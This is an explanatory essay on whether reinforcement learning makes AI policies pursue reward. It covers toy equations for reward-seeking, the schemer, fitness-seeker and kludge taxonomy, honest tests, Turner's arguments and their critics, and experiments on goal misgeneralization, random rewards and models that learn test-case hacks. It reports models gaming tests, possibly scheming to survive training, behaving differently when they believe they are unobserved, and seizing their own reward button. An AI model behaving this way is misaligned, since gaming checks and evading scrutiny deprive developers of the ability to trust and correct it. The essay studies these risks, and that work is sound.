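The variety of training tasks may also be smaller than it looks. Developers could train a policy on ten thousand programming tasks and score all of them with unit tests. The goal of making the tests pass would then work for every task, and the policy wouldn't need to think about a grader or a reward. If there are only a few scoring methods, a few such motives could be enough to earn the maximum reward. This argument therefore depends on how many training tasks differ so much that a habit learned in one doesn't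 help in another.

### A toy model of the competition

*Physics of RL* turns the generality argument into equations. Each run in training either contains reasoning about how to get reward or doesn't. Write p for the chance that it does, s for the expected reward when it does, and l for the expected reward when it doesn't. The essay calls l the local skill. Then:

expected reward = p·s + (1 − p)·l

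Each of the three quantities lies between 0 and 1, and each is a sigmoid of a single underlying number that training can raise or lower. The sigmoid of x is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve whose slope is its height times one minus its height. Gradient ascent on the expected reward therefore moves the three underlying numbers at these rates:

- for the chance of seeking reward, p(1 − p)(s − l)
- for the skill with reward-seeking, p·s(1 − s)
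- for the local skill, (1 − p)·l(1 − l)

In the essay, a further constant called a learnability multiplies each rate. Here all three are 1.

The policy becomes more likely to seek reward only while s is greater than l, meaning that thinking about reward helps. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the policy uses it, so a policy that rarely thinks about reward gets little practice at using those thoughts to score highly.

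Suppose reward-seeking starts in 1 per cent of runs and helps a lot, so that p = 0.01, s = 0.6 and l = 0.3. The second column below gives the rates at the start of training on one environment (one kind of task with its own scoring). The third gives the rates in each of 100 such environments, assuming that reward-seeking and its accompanying skill transfer fully between environments and local skill doesn't transfer.

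| Starting rate | 1 environment | 100 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeking reward | 0.003 | 0.30 |
| Skill with reward-seeking | 0.0024 | 0.24 |
| Local skill | 0.208 | 0.208 |

With one environment, local skill initially grows about 70 times as fast as the chance of seeking reward, but local skill is the slowest of the three to grow when there are 100 environments.

These are only the starting rates. All three change during training, so finding the outcome means following the equations forward in time. With one environment, local skill overtakes skill at reward-seeking after about 5.3 units of time. By then the chance of seeking reward has risen only from 1.00 to about 1.01 per cent, and it falls afterwards because s − l is negative. With 100 environments, the policy seeks reward in over 90 per cent of runs after about 3.4 units. Local skill has reached only about 0.47 by then,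 and it improves very slowly from there because the policy has almost stopped using it.

### Critical diversity

In *Physics of RL*, "critical diversity" is the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking takes over. In the example above, it lies between 30 and 50, because reward-seeking takes over with 50 environments but with 30 peaks at about 1.6 per cent before local skill overtakes it.

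The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs. As long as p is small, the number of environments and p affect the two reward-seeking rates only through their product. Starting from 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent therefore raises the critical diversity about tenfold, to between 300 and 500. This relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, and the essay reports lines close to that. It calls them scaling laws, by analogy with the regularities that relate a language model's performance to its size. If these laws held for real training, a low starting rate of reward-seeking would not give lasting protection, because developers keep adding environments.

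But the result depends heavily on transfer. If an update in one environment has only 1 per cent as much effect in each of the others, 100 environments speed up reward-seeking by a factor of about 2 instead of 100, and local skill wins easily. If local skill transfers as well as reward-seeking does, all three rates rise by the same factor, so training reaches the same result as with one environment, only sooner.

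The essay also simulates environments that differ from one another. It places them at random points in a space of 4 or 100 dimensions, makes transfer weaken with distance, and varies the starting skills and learnabilities. Across 1 to 10,000 environments, reward-seeking again became more common as diversity grew, provided it gave an advantage on average and transferred no worse than local skill. A language model wrote the simulation code.

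In the model, reward-seeking can win even in a single environment if it starts with a large enough advantage and local skill improves slowly. It can also win with no initial advantage if the skill that goes with it is much quicker to learn.

### What the toy model leaves out

The essay lists its own unrealistic assumptions. It assumes that a run either seeks reward or doesn't, that one number can represent the whole tendency to seek reward, and that effects from different environments simply add together. It also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help a policy do the task while thinking about reward. This is hard to believe, because a skill such as programming in Python would probably carry over. The essay notes that relaxing this last assumption would make reward-seeking win more easily.

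One reader objected that the model leaves out the network capacity that skills use. Capacity is limited, and accounting for it could favour reward-seeking or count against it. A single general skill might replace thousands of local ones and save capacity, which would favour reward-seeking. But reward-seeking may be no use without the local skills. A policy that works out that the grader rewards valid proofs still has to find one, and if it can find one, working out what the grader rewards may have been unnecessary. In that case, training would do better to improve the policy's proofs.

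The same reader observed that arithmetic also generalises across environments, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. This objection is more serious than the missing cost term. The toy model compares a general habit of seeking reward only with a collection of local skills, so it leaves out every general habit unrelated to reward. "Work out what the user wants and do it" is as general as "work out what the grader wants and do it". The model includes only the second, so we can't use it to predict which of the two training would produce.

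Flaws in the reward could decide whether the policy comes to seek reward or to help the user, so the two arguments depend on each other. Generality is a reason to expect a few broad motives instead of thousands of separate habits, and the graders' mistakes are a reason to expect the broad motive to be about graders and not about users. In the example with 4 mistaken grades in 100, however, the advantage is only 0.04 per task, much less than the 0.3 that reward-seeking starts with in the toy model. The wish to help the user is probably also far more common at the start, since supervised fine-tuning has just taught the model to act as an assistant. Whether reward-seeking overcomes that head start depends on quantities that nobody has measured in a large training run.

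*Physics of RL* describes checking its equations against existing large runs as hopeless, because too many things change at once. It proposes fine-tuning a small language model to reason about reward some of the time, building environments where this reasoning helps by a known amount, and measuring how the habit spreads. Until someone runs this experiment, the equations are mainly a source of hypotheses. One of these, that training can make reward-seeking more common, has some support from real models. The essay mentions reasoning about reward that appeared even though no one set out to train it, and Apollo Research reports measurements indicating that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking over the course of training.

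### Reward-seekers, schemers and kludges

Even if both arguments succeed, they don't single out reward as what a policy will pursue. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes training as a chain of causes. The coding agent's actions make tests pass. Passed tests produce reward, and reward strengthens whatever motive led to the actions, so that motive still shapes the model's behaviour when people use it. That influence has further consequences in the world. A motive can aim at any point along the chain and still earn the maximum reward in training.

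The essay sorts such motives into three families. A fitness-seeker aims at surviving training, or at a close cause of its survival, such as reward. A schemer aims at a later outcome that it can bring about only if it survives. A kludge is a mixture of aims from earlier in the causal chain that leads to survival, such as passing tests in coding tasks and agreeing with the user in conversation, which together happen to cover everything that training rewards.

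| Family | Why training might produce it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | One aim covers every task, with no need to reason about distant plans | Developers may notice it and train it away |
| Schemers | One aim covers every task, and a huge number of long-term goals would serve | It needs extra reasoning that earns nothing in training |
| Kludges | Local habits are quick to run, and a few may be enough | It has no habit ready for an unfamiliar task |

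The table lists one reason to expect schemers and one reason to doubt them. There are far more possible long-term goals than versions of "get reward", so if training picked at random from all the motives that score well, it would nearly always pick a schemer. But training doesn't pick at random, and Redwood Research argues that a schemer has to carry a rule such as "seek reward only because it serves my long-term goal, and stop when it doesn't". The second half of that rule is never used during training, so it may disappear and leave a plain fitness-seeker. How much weight the counting argument deserves depends on how one counts goals, and there is no agreed way to count them.

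Fitness-seekers also differ in which rewards they seek. The classic reward-seeker wants reward only on the current episode, so it would expose errors it had just tried to hide if finding them earned a separate reward. Another type cares only about the return that follows its current action. When a single reward arrives at the end and later rewards count in full, every action has the same return, so this type behaves like the classic one. The two types can behave differently when training scores different actions by different standards.

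A deployment influence-seeker wants to be the model people end up using, whether or not this earns it reward now. Redwood Research describes an experiment that could distinguish it from a classic reward-seeker. Developers put a model in a sealed environment and truthfully offer it control over its own reward. A reward-seeker takes the offer, even though it knows the developers will then retrain it. An influence-seeker declines, because accepting would stop it from being the model people end up using. Redwood Research calls such experiments honest tests, and admits that a model may not believe the offer.

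Honest tests change the selection argument because developers then select for more than reward. If they discard or retrain every model that fails, a pure reward-seeker is no longer among the models most likely to survive, however well it scores. The survivors could have the motives the developers wanted, or they could be influence-seekers, schemers, or reward-seekers that have learned to distrust the offers made in the tests. Redwood Research regards this second possibility as a serious danger of training models until they pass tests for misaligned motives.

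The reinforcement frame would lead us to expect kludges. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* emphasises selection but still takes kludges seriously, and considers it highly plausible that training has too little variety to gradually remove them. It cites a model studied at Anthropic that cared about reward hacking when writing code but behaved well in conversation. Redwood Research expects real models to have mixed motives, with some fitness-seeking alongside other aims, good and bad.

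In a mixed model, much depends on how the fitness-seeking part behaves after deployment, when there may be no reward left to pursue. Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of model. The first pursues reward only to the extent that it believes it is in training, and lets its other motives take over when it is confident that it isn't. The second always acts on the chance that it is still in training, however small. Training should favour the second kind, because the first will sometimes pursue reward less when it wrongly believes that it isn't being scored. But this pressure could be weak. If a model is never as confident during training that it has been deployed as it is in real use, the two kinds behave identically throughout training, so the reward doesn't favour either.

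## Why reward might only strengthen the behaviour that preceded it

The best-known case against expecting policies to pursue reward starts from the update rule. Turner made it in *Reward is not the optimization target*, the 2022 essay in which he defined a reward optimiser. He argues mostly through examples, but the reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Reward changes a policy only through credit assignment, the part of the learning algorithm that works out which weights to change and by how much.
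2. Credit assignment strengthens the computations that were active before the reward and helped to bring it about.
3. Early in training, those computations concern the task and not the reward.
4. An agent that already cares about the task, and understands how training works, will avoid anything that would retrain it to care about reward.

If all four are true, training at first does little to strengthen thoughts about reward, and by the time it could strengthen them more, the agent has a reason to prevent that.

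### The robot and the button

Turner's main example is a robot learning to put trash in a can. Whenever it succeeds, a person presses a button, which triggers a weight update that makes the robot's recent actions more likely. Turner proposes calling what the button delivers a "cognition-updater" instead of a "reward", because "reward" sounds pleasant and readers then assume the robot must want it.

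While the robot puts trash away, its network is presumably computing where the trash lies, how to grip it and where the can is. The update therefore strengthens links such as the one from seeing trash in the middle of the camera image to grabbing it. Suppose the robot works out that the button causes the updates, and considers pressing it. Turner asks why it would. A press would make further presses more likely, but no past update has strengthened a wish for updates, because no such wish contributed to the behaviour that earned them.

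Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope remarked that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values in ways it would reject. The robot would then be seeking power rather than reward, though the danger to anyone in its way might be the same.

Turner also describes how a reward optimiser could arise. In his example, someone goes for pizza with friends after work, thinking about the company, the way to the shop and where their wallet is. When the pizza triggers a reward in the brain, those thoughts grow stronger. If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would grow stronger, and enough repetitions would produce someone who acts for reward. So the most direct route to a reward optimiser starts with an agent that already makes some decisions for the sake of reward. Renaming reward a "cognition-updater"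 removes a misleading association, but an agent could still pursue it if thoughts about it had led to updates before.

### What an update strengthens

For REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO, the first premise mostly just describes the algorithm. The reward affects the policy only by scaling the weight update, unless someone also supplies it to the policy as an input.

The second premise needs more care, because the gradient doesn't identify which actions caused a reward. Turner writes as if credit assignment finds the thoughts responsible, but the gradient only gives the exact effect of a small change in each weight on the probability of the chosen action. Basic GRPO therefore also strengthens the false starts in an answer that passes.

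Turner corrected another part of this premise. His essay originally claimed that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he revised this to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, because reward is not generally limited to strengthening computations that already exist. Two earlier examples show why the original claim needed correcting. In Williams's unit with the light and the buzzer, both weights started at 0, so neither signal had any influence on the output until a reward created one. In the two-action policy with a baseline, sampling "right" and getting a below-average reward raised the probability of "left", although the policy had not just chosen it.

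What survives the correction is the claim that an update depends on the weights already in place. A small network shows how. Suppose it decides whether to act by adding up two routes, each a chain of two connections, and each route contributes the product of its two weights to the log-odds of acting. The route that carries information about trash has weights 1 and 1, so it contributes 1. The other route carries information about reward. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight in its chain, since a change in one connection matters only as far as the other passes it on. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 1 for acting, one update takes the trash route from 1 to about 1.054. What happens to the reward route depends on where it starts:

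| Starting weights of the reward route | Contribution before | Contribution after one update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.01 | about 0.0105 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | about 0.027 |

In the first row, the trash route gains about a hundred times as much as the reward route. In the second, the reward route never starts to form, however many updates follow. In the third, which is the case that made Turner's correction necessary, half of the reward route already exists, perhaps because the network uses it for something else, and a single update connects it.

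In the first row, both routes grow by the same proportion, about 5.4 per cent, so the reward route keeps its small share of the total. It could catch up if it later proved more useful than the other route on some tasks.

In Turner's general version of this idea, a network learns most easily by building on concepts and reasoning it already has. An agent that runs away from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can learn to run away from large furry animals, because its network already does most of the necessary computation. He connects the idea with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much an update on one input changes the output on another. In Williams's unit, for instance, an update with both signals on changes the log-odds for the light alone half as much as it changes the log-odds for the pair.

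For small steps this is calculus, and nobody disputes it. Turner says only that the kernel of a large network seems to adapt during training so that the network learns faster along directions it has already learned, which is an empirical claim. There is much less support for the further claim that what an update strengthens corresponds to thoughts we could name in English, such as "grab the trash" or "get the reward". Turner isn't certain that describing gradient updates in words this way is legitimate, and does it because he has no better way. The third premise relies on such descriptions, because it sorts computations into those about the task and those about the reward.

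### Thoughts that are there from the start

Turner anticipated an obvious objection to the third premise. An untrained agent might think "if putting trash away leads to reward, then grab the trash", and training would strengthen that thought from the beginning. Turner replied that if the robot worked in a blue room, nobody would expect it to think "if putting trash away leads to the wall being blue, then grab the trash" and end up caring about blue walls, and he asked why reward should be any different.

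This is a decent answer for a robot that starts from random weights, since its network begins with no concept of reward or walls. It doesn't work for a language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner conceded this in a note added to the essay in 2025. He had not realised that pretraining would make thoughts about reward possible early in reinforcement learning. He now thinks RLHF may well reinforce them, but says we still need evidence to settle the matter.

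He explained elsewhere that he had gone wrong by thinking about people, who come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system, and about a robot whose trainer presses a "+1" button. In the 2022 essay, he did warn that pretraining changes the starting point in ways he had not yet analysed. He still predicts that ordinary training won't turn a model into a reward optimiser, but he considers that outcome more likely than he did in 2022.

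The concession makes the third premise a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no claim. In the table above, it corresponds to starting both weights at 0.1 instead of 0. The share of a pretrained model's computation that concerns the grader probably varies a lot between tasks. A coding problem with a visible test file is much more likely to prompt computation about the grader than a request for a poem is.

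The concession matters more because many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and training treats that reasoning as part of the response. If a model writes that the tests cover only two inputs, and its answer then passes, the update makes that sentence more likely in similar situations, along with the rest of the response. The update literally strengthens a thought about the grader, because the thought is made of tokens whose probability it directly raises, rather than hidden circuits. This doesn't show whether the model wrote the sentence because it wants reward.

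### Would an agent protect what it cares about?

The fourth premise is that an agent that has learned to care about putting trash away won't press the button, because it can foresee that doing so would turn it into an agent that presses buttons and leaves the trash on the floor. The same reasoning works for nearly any goal other than reward, so Turner expects agents to settle on a goal that went along with reward in training before they come to value reward itself. He thinks this is also why people usually don't seek out direct stimulation of their own reward systems, since they care about things like dogs and can foresee that the stimulation would make them stop caring.

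This requires a lot of the agent, which has to know that the button causes updates and what those updates would do to it. It also needs a goal that extends beyond the current episode. A robot whose only goal is to clean this room today has no reason to prevent a later version of itself from pressing buttons instead. The agent must have both the knowledge and the goal before it first encounters the flaw in its reward.

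Turner advises keeping the button out of the robot's reach until it can understand the effects, because it might otherwise press the button early on, while it is still exploring. He compares this to keeping cocaine out of a crib until the child can understand addiction. This is sensible advice for developers, but it gives no reason to expect training to go well without that precaution. It is also easier to apply to a physical button than to a grader that makes mistakes. If the coding agent's test suite contains a faulty test, developers have no single button to keep out of reach. The agent could be rewarded for wrong code whenever that test comes up, perhaps in the first week of training.

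The agent's refusal must also be very reliable. Suppose putting trash away earns a reward of 1, pressing the button earns 10, and the robot presses it by accident once in a thousand episodes. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the average reward as the baseline, one press raises the chance of another from 0.1 per cent to about 0.6 per cent, and a second press raises it to about 3.4 per cent. An agent that understands its training might predict this, but it can't reverse an update.

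Readers of the essay disagreed about how closely reward has to match the task for an agent to end up caring about the task. One critic thought the match would have to be nearly perfect in practice, which is a very demanding condition. Another reader replied that a strong correlation in the first few examples might be enough. After those, the agent could want to complete the task, want reward, or want both to different degrees. If it mostly wanted to complete the task, it might by then understand its situation well enough to avoid cases where reward and the task diverge. He admitted that it is hard to predict which of the three outcomes would occur.

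A separate exchange raised a more basic problem, which is that the best way for an agent to protect its goal depends on what training selects. Suppose a policy wants raspberries to get eaten. If training keeps or discards whole policies, as evolution does with organisms, the policy should collect as much reward as it can on every task, even those unrelated to raspberries, so that a policy with its goal survives. If training instead adjusts parts of a policy according to what they have just done, as learning does within a lifetime, the policy should earn reward for doing what it values and turn down reward for anything else, even if this lowers its total reward.

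Turner's fourth premise assumes that training reinforces the behaviour that preceded reward, rather than selecting whole policies by how much reward they get. Weight updates mostly work that way, but developers add some selection of whole policies when they keep the best of several runs. Under such selection, an agent that cares only about trash and understands its situation would press the button if doing so helped it survive, which makes it a schemer. The fourth premise could then be right about what the agent wants to protect but wrong about what it does. The reader who distinguished the two kinds of training suggested telling a policy which kind each episode uses, and checking whether it collects more reward when whole policies are selected. If it did, that would show it can reason about its own training. He called this kind of scheme "hare-brained", and nobody in the thread reported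 trying it.

### Breeding dogs instead of feeding them

Ringer's *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* (December 2022) restates part of Turner's argument in terms of selection, whereas Turner's favourite image is of reward as a chisel that cuts grooves into the agent. People usually explain reinforcement learning with a dog that learns to sit because it likes the biscuits it gets for sitting, but Ringer argues that nothing in the standard set-up corresponds to the biscuit. If the model were conscious, it would wake up with no memories, act for a while, lose consciousness and wake up again slightly altered. He proposes a different analogy, which he admits is gruesome, in which someone asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the others. Eventually the dogs sit on command without any of them ever having had a biscuit.

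He then applies this to the worry that models trained with RLHF will deceive people to get more reward, which he thinks confuses two dangers. In the first, people approve of some answers they would reject if they knew more, and training makes such answers more common, whether or not the model has goals. In the second, a model already chooses its actions to meet an internal goal that closely tracks approval. Training favours such a model, which may then deceive people to meet its goal. Ringer had thought it certain that models would play along with training, but after making this distinction he reread Cotra's writing on the subject and came to see that outcome as possible instead.

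The first danger is better supported than the second, since it needs only the update rule and graders who make mistakes. On the second, Ringer says it should be obvious that a model won't learn the goal "get more reward", because the model never sees the reward. This argument has two weaknesses. A language model can know about reward from text without ever observing its own, just as people can want a promotion they have never had. Developers can also give a model its reward as an input, as one reader pointed out.

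The other weak point is Ringer's statement that training obviously favours a model whose internal goal tracks approval. A comment under *Models Don't "Get Reward"* objects that this depends on which models can be reached by small changes to the weights. A model might earn a very high reward while all the models around it earn little, and then no path leads to it. The analogy of the hundred dogs is misleading here because a breeder picks among animals that already differ in many ways, while a gradient update changes one network slightly. Anyone who argues that selection would produce a particular kind of model therefore needs to describe a path to it on which reward never falls, or explain how noise would carry the model through the stretches where it does.

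### Whether anyone thought otherwise

Many of the objections in the comments on Turner's essay were to his belief that other people had missed the point, rather than to his reasoning. Two researchers told him that their 2019 paper, which warned that a trained system might pursue a different goal from the one it was scored on, already contained his main idea. Another reader quoted Eric Drexler, who had described rewards in 2019 as signals that guide training, not as things the agent values.

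Turner replied that the 2019 paper on trained systems' goals calls the reward function an "objective" throughout, which he compared to calling a blue cake red. The researchers considered this a difference in terminology. They said their account of deceptive systems makes no sense unless training works by strengthening what is already in the network. One of them suspected that everybody in the field kept failing to understand an explanation, working the idea out alone, and concluding that the explanation had left it out. Turner later reread some of the older work and accepted that at least a few people had understood. He thought many colleagues still reasoned as though policies sought reward, even though they would give the right answer if asked, and said he had to explain the point every week.

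Another critic recommended always specifying whether "target" means the target of the learning algorithm or of the policy, and disliked Turner's title for suggesting that there is only one. The distinction proved useful in the same thread, where Turner had attacked a well-known paper for claiming that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, and had complained that nobody in reinforcement learning had objected. The critic answered that reward could be enough to produce intelligent behaviour whether or not the policy aims at reward. Turner reread the paper, decided he had misunderstood part of it, and provisionally withdrew his comment.

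The same critic objected to the essay's claim that reward does not "magically" create thoughts about reward and then reinforce them. He said a sufficiently intelligent policy will think about reward anyway, because it understands machine learning and its own situation. Turner changed "magically" to "automatically". The critic's stronger argument was that if both sides expect agents to value reward as a means to other things, some agents will plausibly also value it for its own sake, unless the two kinds of value arise in very different ways. He added that the distinction is not sharp in people. Turner's position depends on this distinction, because he accepts that agents may have a secondary interest in reward and denies only that it will be their main one.

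Turner had some evidence that people made this mistake. In a later comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, he described a talk in which Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, presented reinforcement learning as producing systems that maximise reward. Turner recalled that Bengio was incredulous when Turner disagreed. A reader wondered whether the two had misunderstood each other, with Bengio describing what training searches for and Turner describing what the policy does. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio had meant trained policies in situations outside their training, though he found Bengio's later clarifications hard to reconcile with the slides.

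Olli Järviniemi's review of the essay is useful because he had made the mistake himself and credits Turner with correcting it. He later retracted the review, partly because people he respected disagreed with Turner, and then reinstated it with a clarification. He still holds that nobody can establish by definition that policies optimise reward, but he thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely and sees no conflict between that and the essay. He reads the four premises as reasons not to assume that policies optimise reward, rather than as a prediction that they don't.

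### A schedule of updates

Turner also claims that a reward function is a schedule of updates, not a statement of how good each outcome is. This would hold even if every trained agent pursued reward. Suppose the two-action policy gets a reward of 1 for "left" and 0 for "right", and we add 1 to both. "Left" is still better by 1, so the rewards still make the same statement of value. But if training uses no baseline, the individual updates change. Sampling "right" used to leave the policy unchanged and now strengthens "right", although the average update stays the same.

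Turner's supporting example is reward shaping, the practice of rewarding intermediate steps to help learning get started. A robot that moves at random might need thousands of episodes to get one piece of trash into the can. Its designer could give a reward of 1 for that and 0.1 for picking a piece up. The designer adds the 0.1 to strengthen picking things up while the robot can do little else, not because they believe holding trash is a tenth as good as a clean floor.

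Shaping supports Turner's reading, but it also shows why designers still ask which behaviour would earn the most reward. If the robot can drop a piece and pick it up again, twenty pick-ups earn 2.0, while picking it up once and putting it in the can earns 1.1. One remedy is to subtract 0.1 whenever the robot drops a piece outside the can, so that dropping it and picking it up again earns nothing. A designer finds both the problem and the remedy by working out how much reward each behaviour would earn. This check assumes only that the robot may find the loop during training and that reward may then strengthen it, not that the robot wants reward.

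Turner concludes that designers should stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise and concentrate on growing good cognition inside the agent. The critic who disliked his title agreed that cognition is what ultimately matters, but thought the advice misleading in practice, because developers have very few ways to influence what a network learns and gradually improving the reward is one of the best. For instance, they could make the reward depend on activity inside the network, or use AI assistance to judge answers better. Turner replied that he had relatively little idea how to improve a reward in this sense, because he didn't know how a given schedule of rewards affects what the network comes to think and value.

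The critic answered that nobody needs the full translation to expect that rewarding an agent for lying will make it less honest. Turner accepted this, and agreed that developers shouldn't reward obviously bad behaviour. He doubted only the more ambitious claim that rewards based on AI-assisted judgement would produce better cognition. The critic replied that developers could use AI assistance to make more of the common-sense improvements, such as catching an agent's lies. By this point they disagreed about much less than when they started. However, Cotra's warning that penalties for deception may only teach a model to avoid getting caught applies to catching lies with AI assistance too.

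## Experiments in which the same reward teaches different things

Researchers can test whether the reward function alone determines what a policy learns by keeping the reward fixed and changing something else, such as the training levels, the starting model or the wording of a prompt. If it does, the resulting policies should have the same dispositions. Researchers have run such experiments with small game-playing agents and, more recently, with language models.

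### The coin and the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents to play it from screen pixels alone. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin always lay at the far right of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

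An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), found that a baseline agent got the coin 55.50 per cent of the time. A trained agent beat that by only 3.63 per cent, and the difference could come entirely from learning to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

Someone predicting from the reward function would have expected the agent to go for the coin, because only the coin gives reward. The result is less surprising under the reinforcement frame, since heading right and heading for the coin both came before every reward. But nobody could have told from the frame alone which of the two training would strengthen. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn stand-ins that are simpler for the network or give more frequent feedback, which is a claim about networks and levels rather than about reward.

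In a variant of the game, the agents could pass through the wall at the end. Each of the 114 times an agent reached the wall, it kept running right and went through. The critic, the extra network that PPO trains to predict the return, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a coin on the screen made no clear difference to those estimates. The policy and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin, even though they were trained together on the same rewards. An agent that planned by the critic's estimates would have made a different mistake, stopping at the wall instead of running through it.

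Langosco and colleagues also built a maze game in which agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory. The reinforcement frame explains this result better than it explains the CoinRun result. Keys were scarce in training and an agent had to pick one up before every reward, so it is easy to see why key-collecting grew.

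The agents learned different things when the levels changed, even though the reward for the coin stayed at 10. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level went on to collect coins anywhere. But agents can keep relying on a stand-in for the goal even if it sometimes fails in training. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, the agents still relied on its location unless the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

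### Equally good in training

Defenders of the optimisation-target frame can reasonably reply that running right and fetching the coin earn the same reward when the coin is always at the end of the level, so the reward gives no reason to expect agents to learn one rather than the other. When the coin is elsewhere in some training levels, the agents learn to fetch it, as the frame predicts.

The reply makes the frame less useful, because the frame is supposed to predict what a policy will do in new situations, which are the ones people worry about. If the frame applies only where training has already scored the alternatives, it adds little to the claim that training selects for reward, which both sides accept.

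A better version of the reply is that CoinRun agents are small networks with no concept of reward, whereas a language model that has a concept of a grader might work out that the points come from the coin and not the wall. The CoinRun results don't show whether such a model would then go for the coin. They do show that an agent can behave competently and score perfectly in training after learning the wrong thing, and that something other than the reward determined what the agents learned. Experiments on language models give a better idea of what that was.

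### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained models on rewards that carried no information about whether an answer was right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on the MATH-500 problem set, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo 2 families improved little or got worse. Some Qwen models also improved when training rewarded incorrect answers.

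With random rewards, every policy has the same expected reward, so someone reasoning from the reward would predict no systematic change. The reinforcement frame at least gives a reason to look at what each model was already doing. Shao and colleagues did so and proposed that training had amplified Qwen's existing tendency to reason in the style of computer code.

Their explanation depends on the limit that PPO and GRPO put on each update. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent. A token with a probability of 0.90 can't rise by 20 per cent without exceeding 1, so the limit only blocks decreases, below 0.72. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the limit blocks increases above 0.012 and decreases below 0.008. Random rewards push each token up about as often as down, so on balance only the common token gains. If a model's most common way of reasoning is also a good one, the model's score goes up.

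Other researchers soon challenged this, partly on the grounds that Qwen had seen the problems before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.60 per cent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 per cent of their text, compared with 3.80 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on problems from AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition, and on a clean benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

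*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the limit mostly affects how spread out the model's choices are and teaches the model little. It also notes that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to the format of the prompt, which can change their starting score and therefore the apparent gain. Another objection is that the bias from the limit is too small to explain the result, and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, limits and models. The studies do agree that the starting model matters a lot, and that a benchmark older than the model can make almost any reward look useful.

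*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the effect of the starting model better. It trained two starting models on the same responses with the same random rewards, and one changed more than the other. In another test, the prompts were meaningless sequences of tokens. Adding an instruction to solve a maths problem sharply changed the result, although the rewards were random with and without it.

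These results are all mathematics scores, which are only distantly related to what a model pursues. They are decent evidence that a reward without information can bring out something a model already had. They are harder to use against the optimisation-target frame, because random rewards give a policy nothing to optimise.

### Honest answers, reasoning about hacks

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tried to make a model hack tests by training it only on honest answers. Each coding problem came with test cases, one of which was wrong, so code could pass them all only by adding an exception for the wrong one. They first instructed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pass the tests even if this required such an exception, and it hacked them this way 28 per cent of the time.

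The team then discarded the hacks. They sampled ten answers per problem to get enough honest ones, filtered the answers with a language model judge, and checked the results by hand, where they found two or three hacks the judge had missed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 examples.

When the instruction to pass the tests stayed in the prompt, this training made the model hack less. When the team removed the instruction from the training prompts, the model learned to hack more, on new problems of exactly the same kind. It hacked nearly as often as a model trained in the ordinary way on nothing but hacks. (One reader found this last comparison misleading, since the ordinary training kept the instruction and might only have taught the model to obey it.)

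The reasoning that came before the answers probably explains this. In half of the examples this reasoning mentioned the test cases, in 32 per cent the model said it intended to pass them, and in 20 per cent it identified one as incorrect. In some examples the model considered adding an exception and then wrote correct code. Because the instruction had been removed, training taught the model to think about the tests without being asked, and such thinking sometimes leads to a hack.

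Azarbal and her colleagues then trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, hacked less. In every case, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it. A model's starting habits therefore seem to matter here too, because the reasoning about hacking is new to a model that rarely considers it, while the honest ending is new to a model that hacks most of the time.

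This experiment is harder for the optimisation-target frame to explain than CoinRun, where reaching the coin and going right earned the same reward in training. Here the selection rejected every hack, the test problems came from the same distribution, and a policy that never hacked would have had a perfect score. Reasoning from the score alone would predict less hacking. Turner had suggested beforehand that perfect labels might still lead to bad behaviour, and he counted the result as a success for the reinforcement frame, though he admitted that his prediction was less precise than the finding.

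This result calls for caution because the training was a small round of supervised fine-tuning in which no hack ever received a low reward. Continued reinforcement learning that gave hacks zero reward might well remove them. Readers proposed experiments of this kind, and one expected hacking to fall eventually even if the team just kept training on the honest examples. The team also thinks this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

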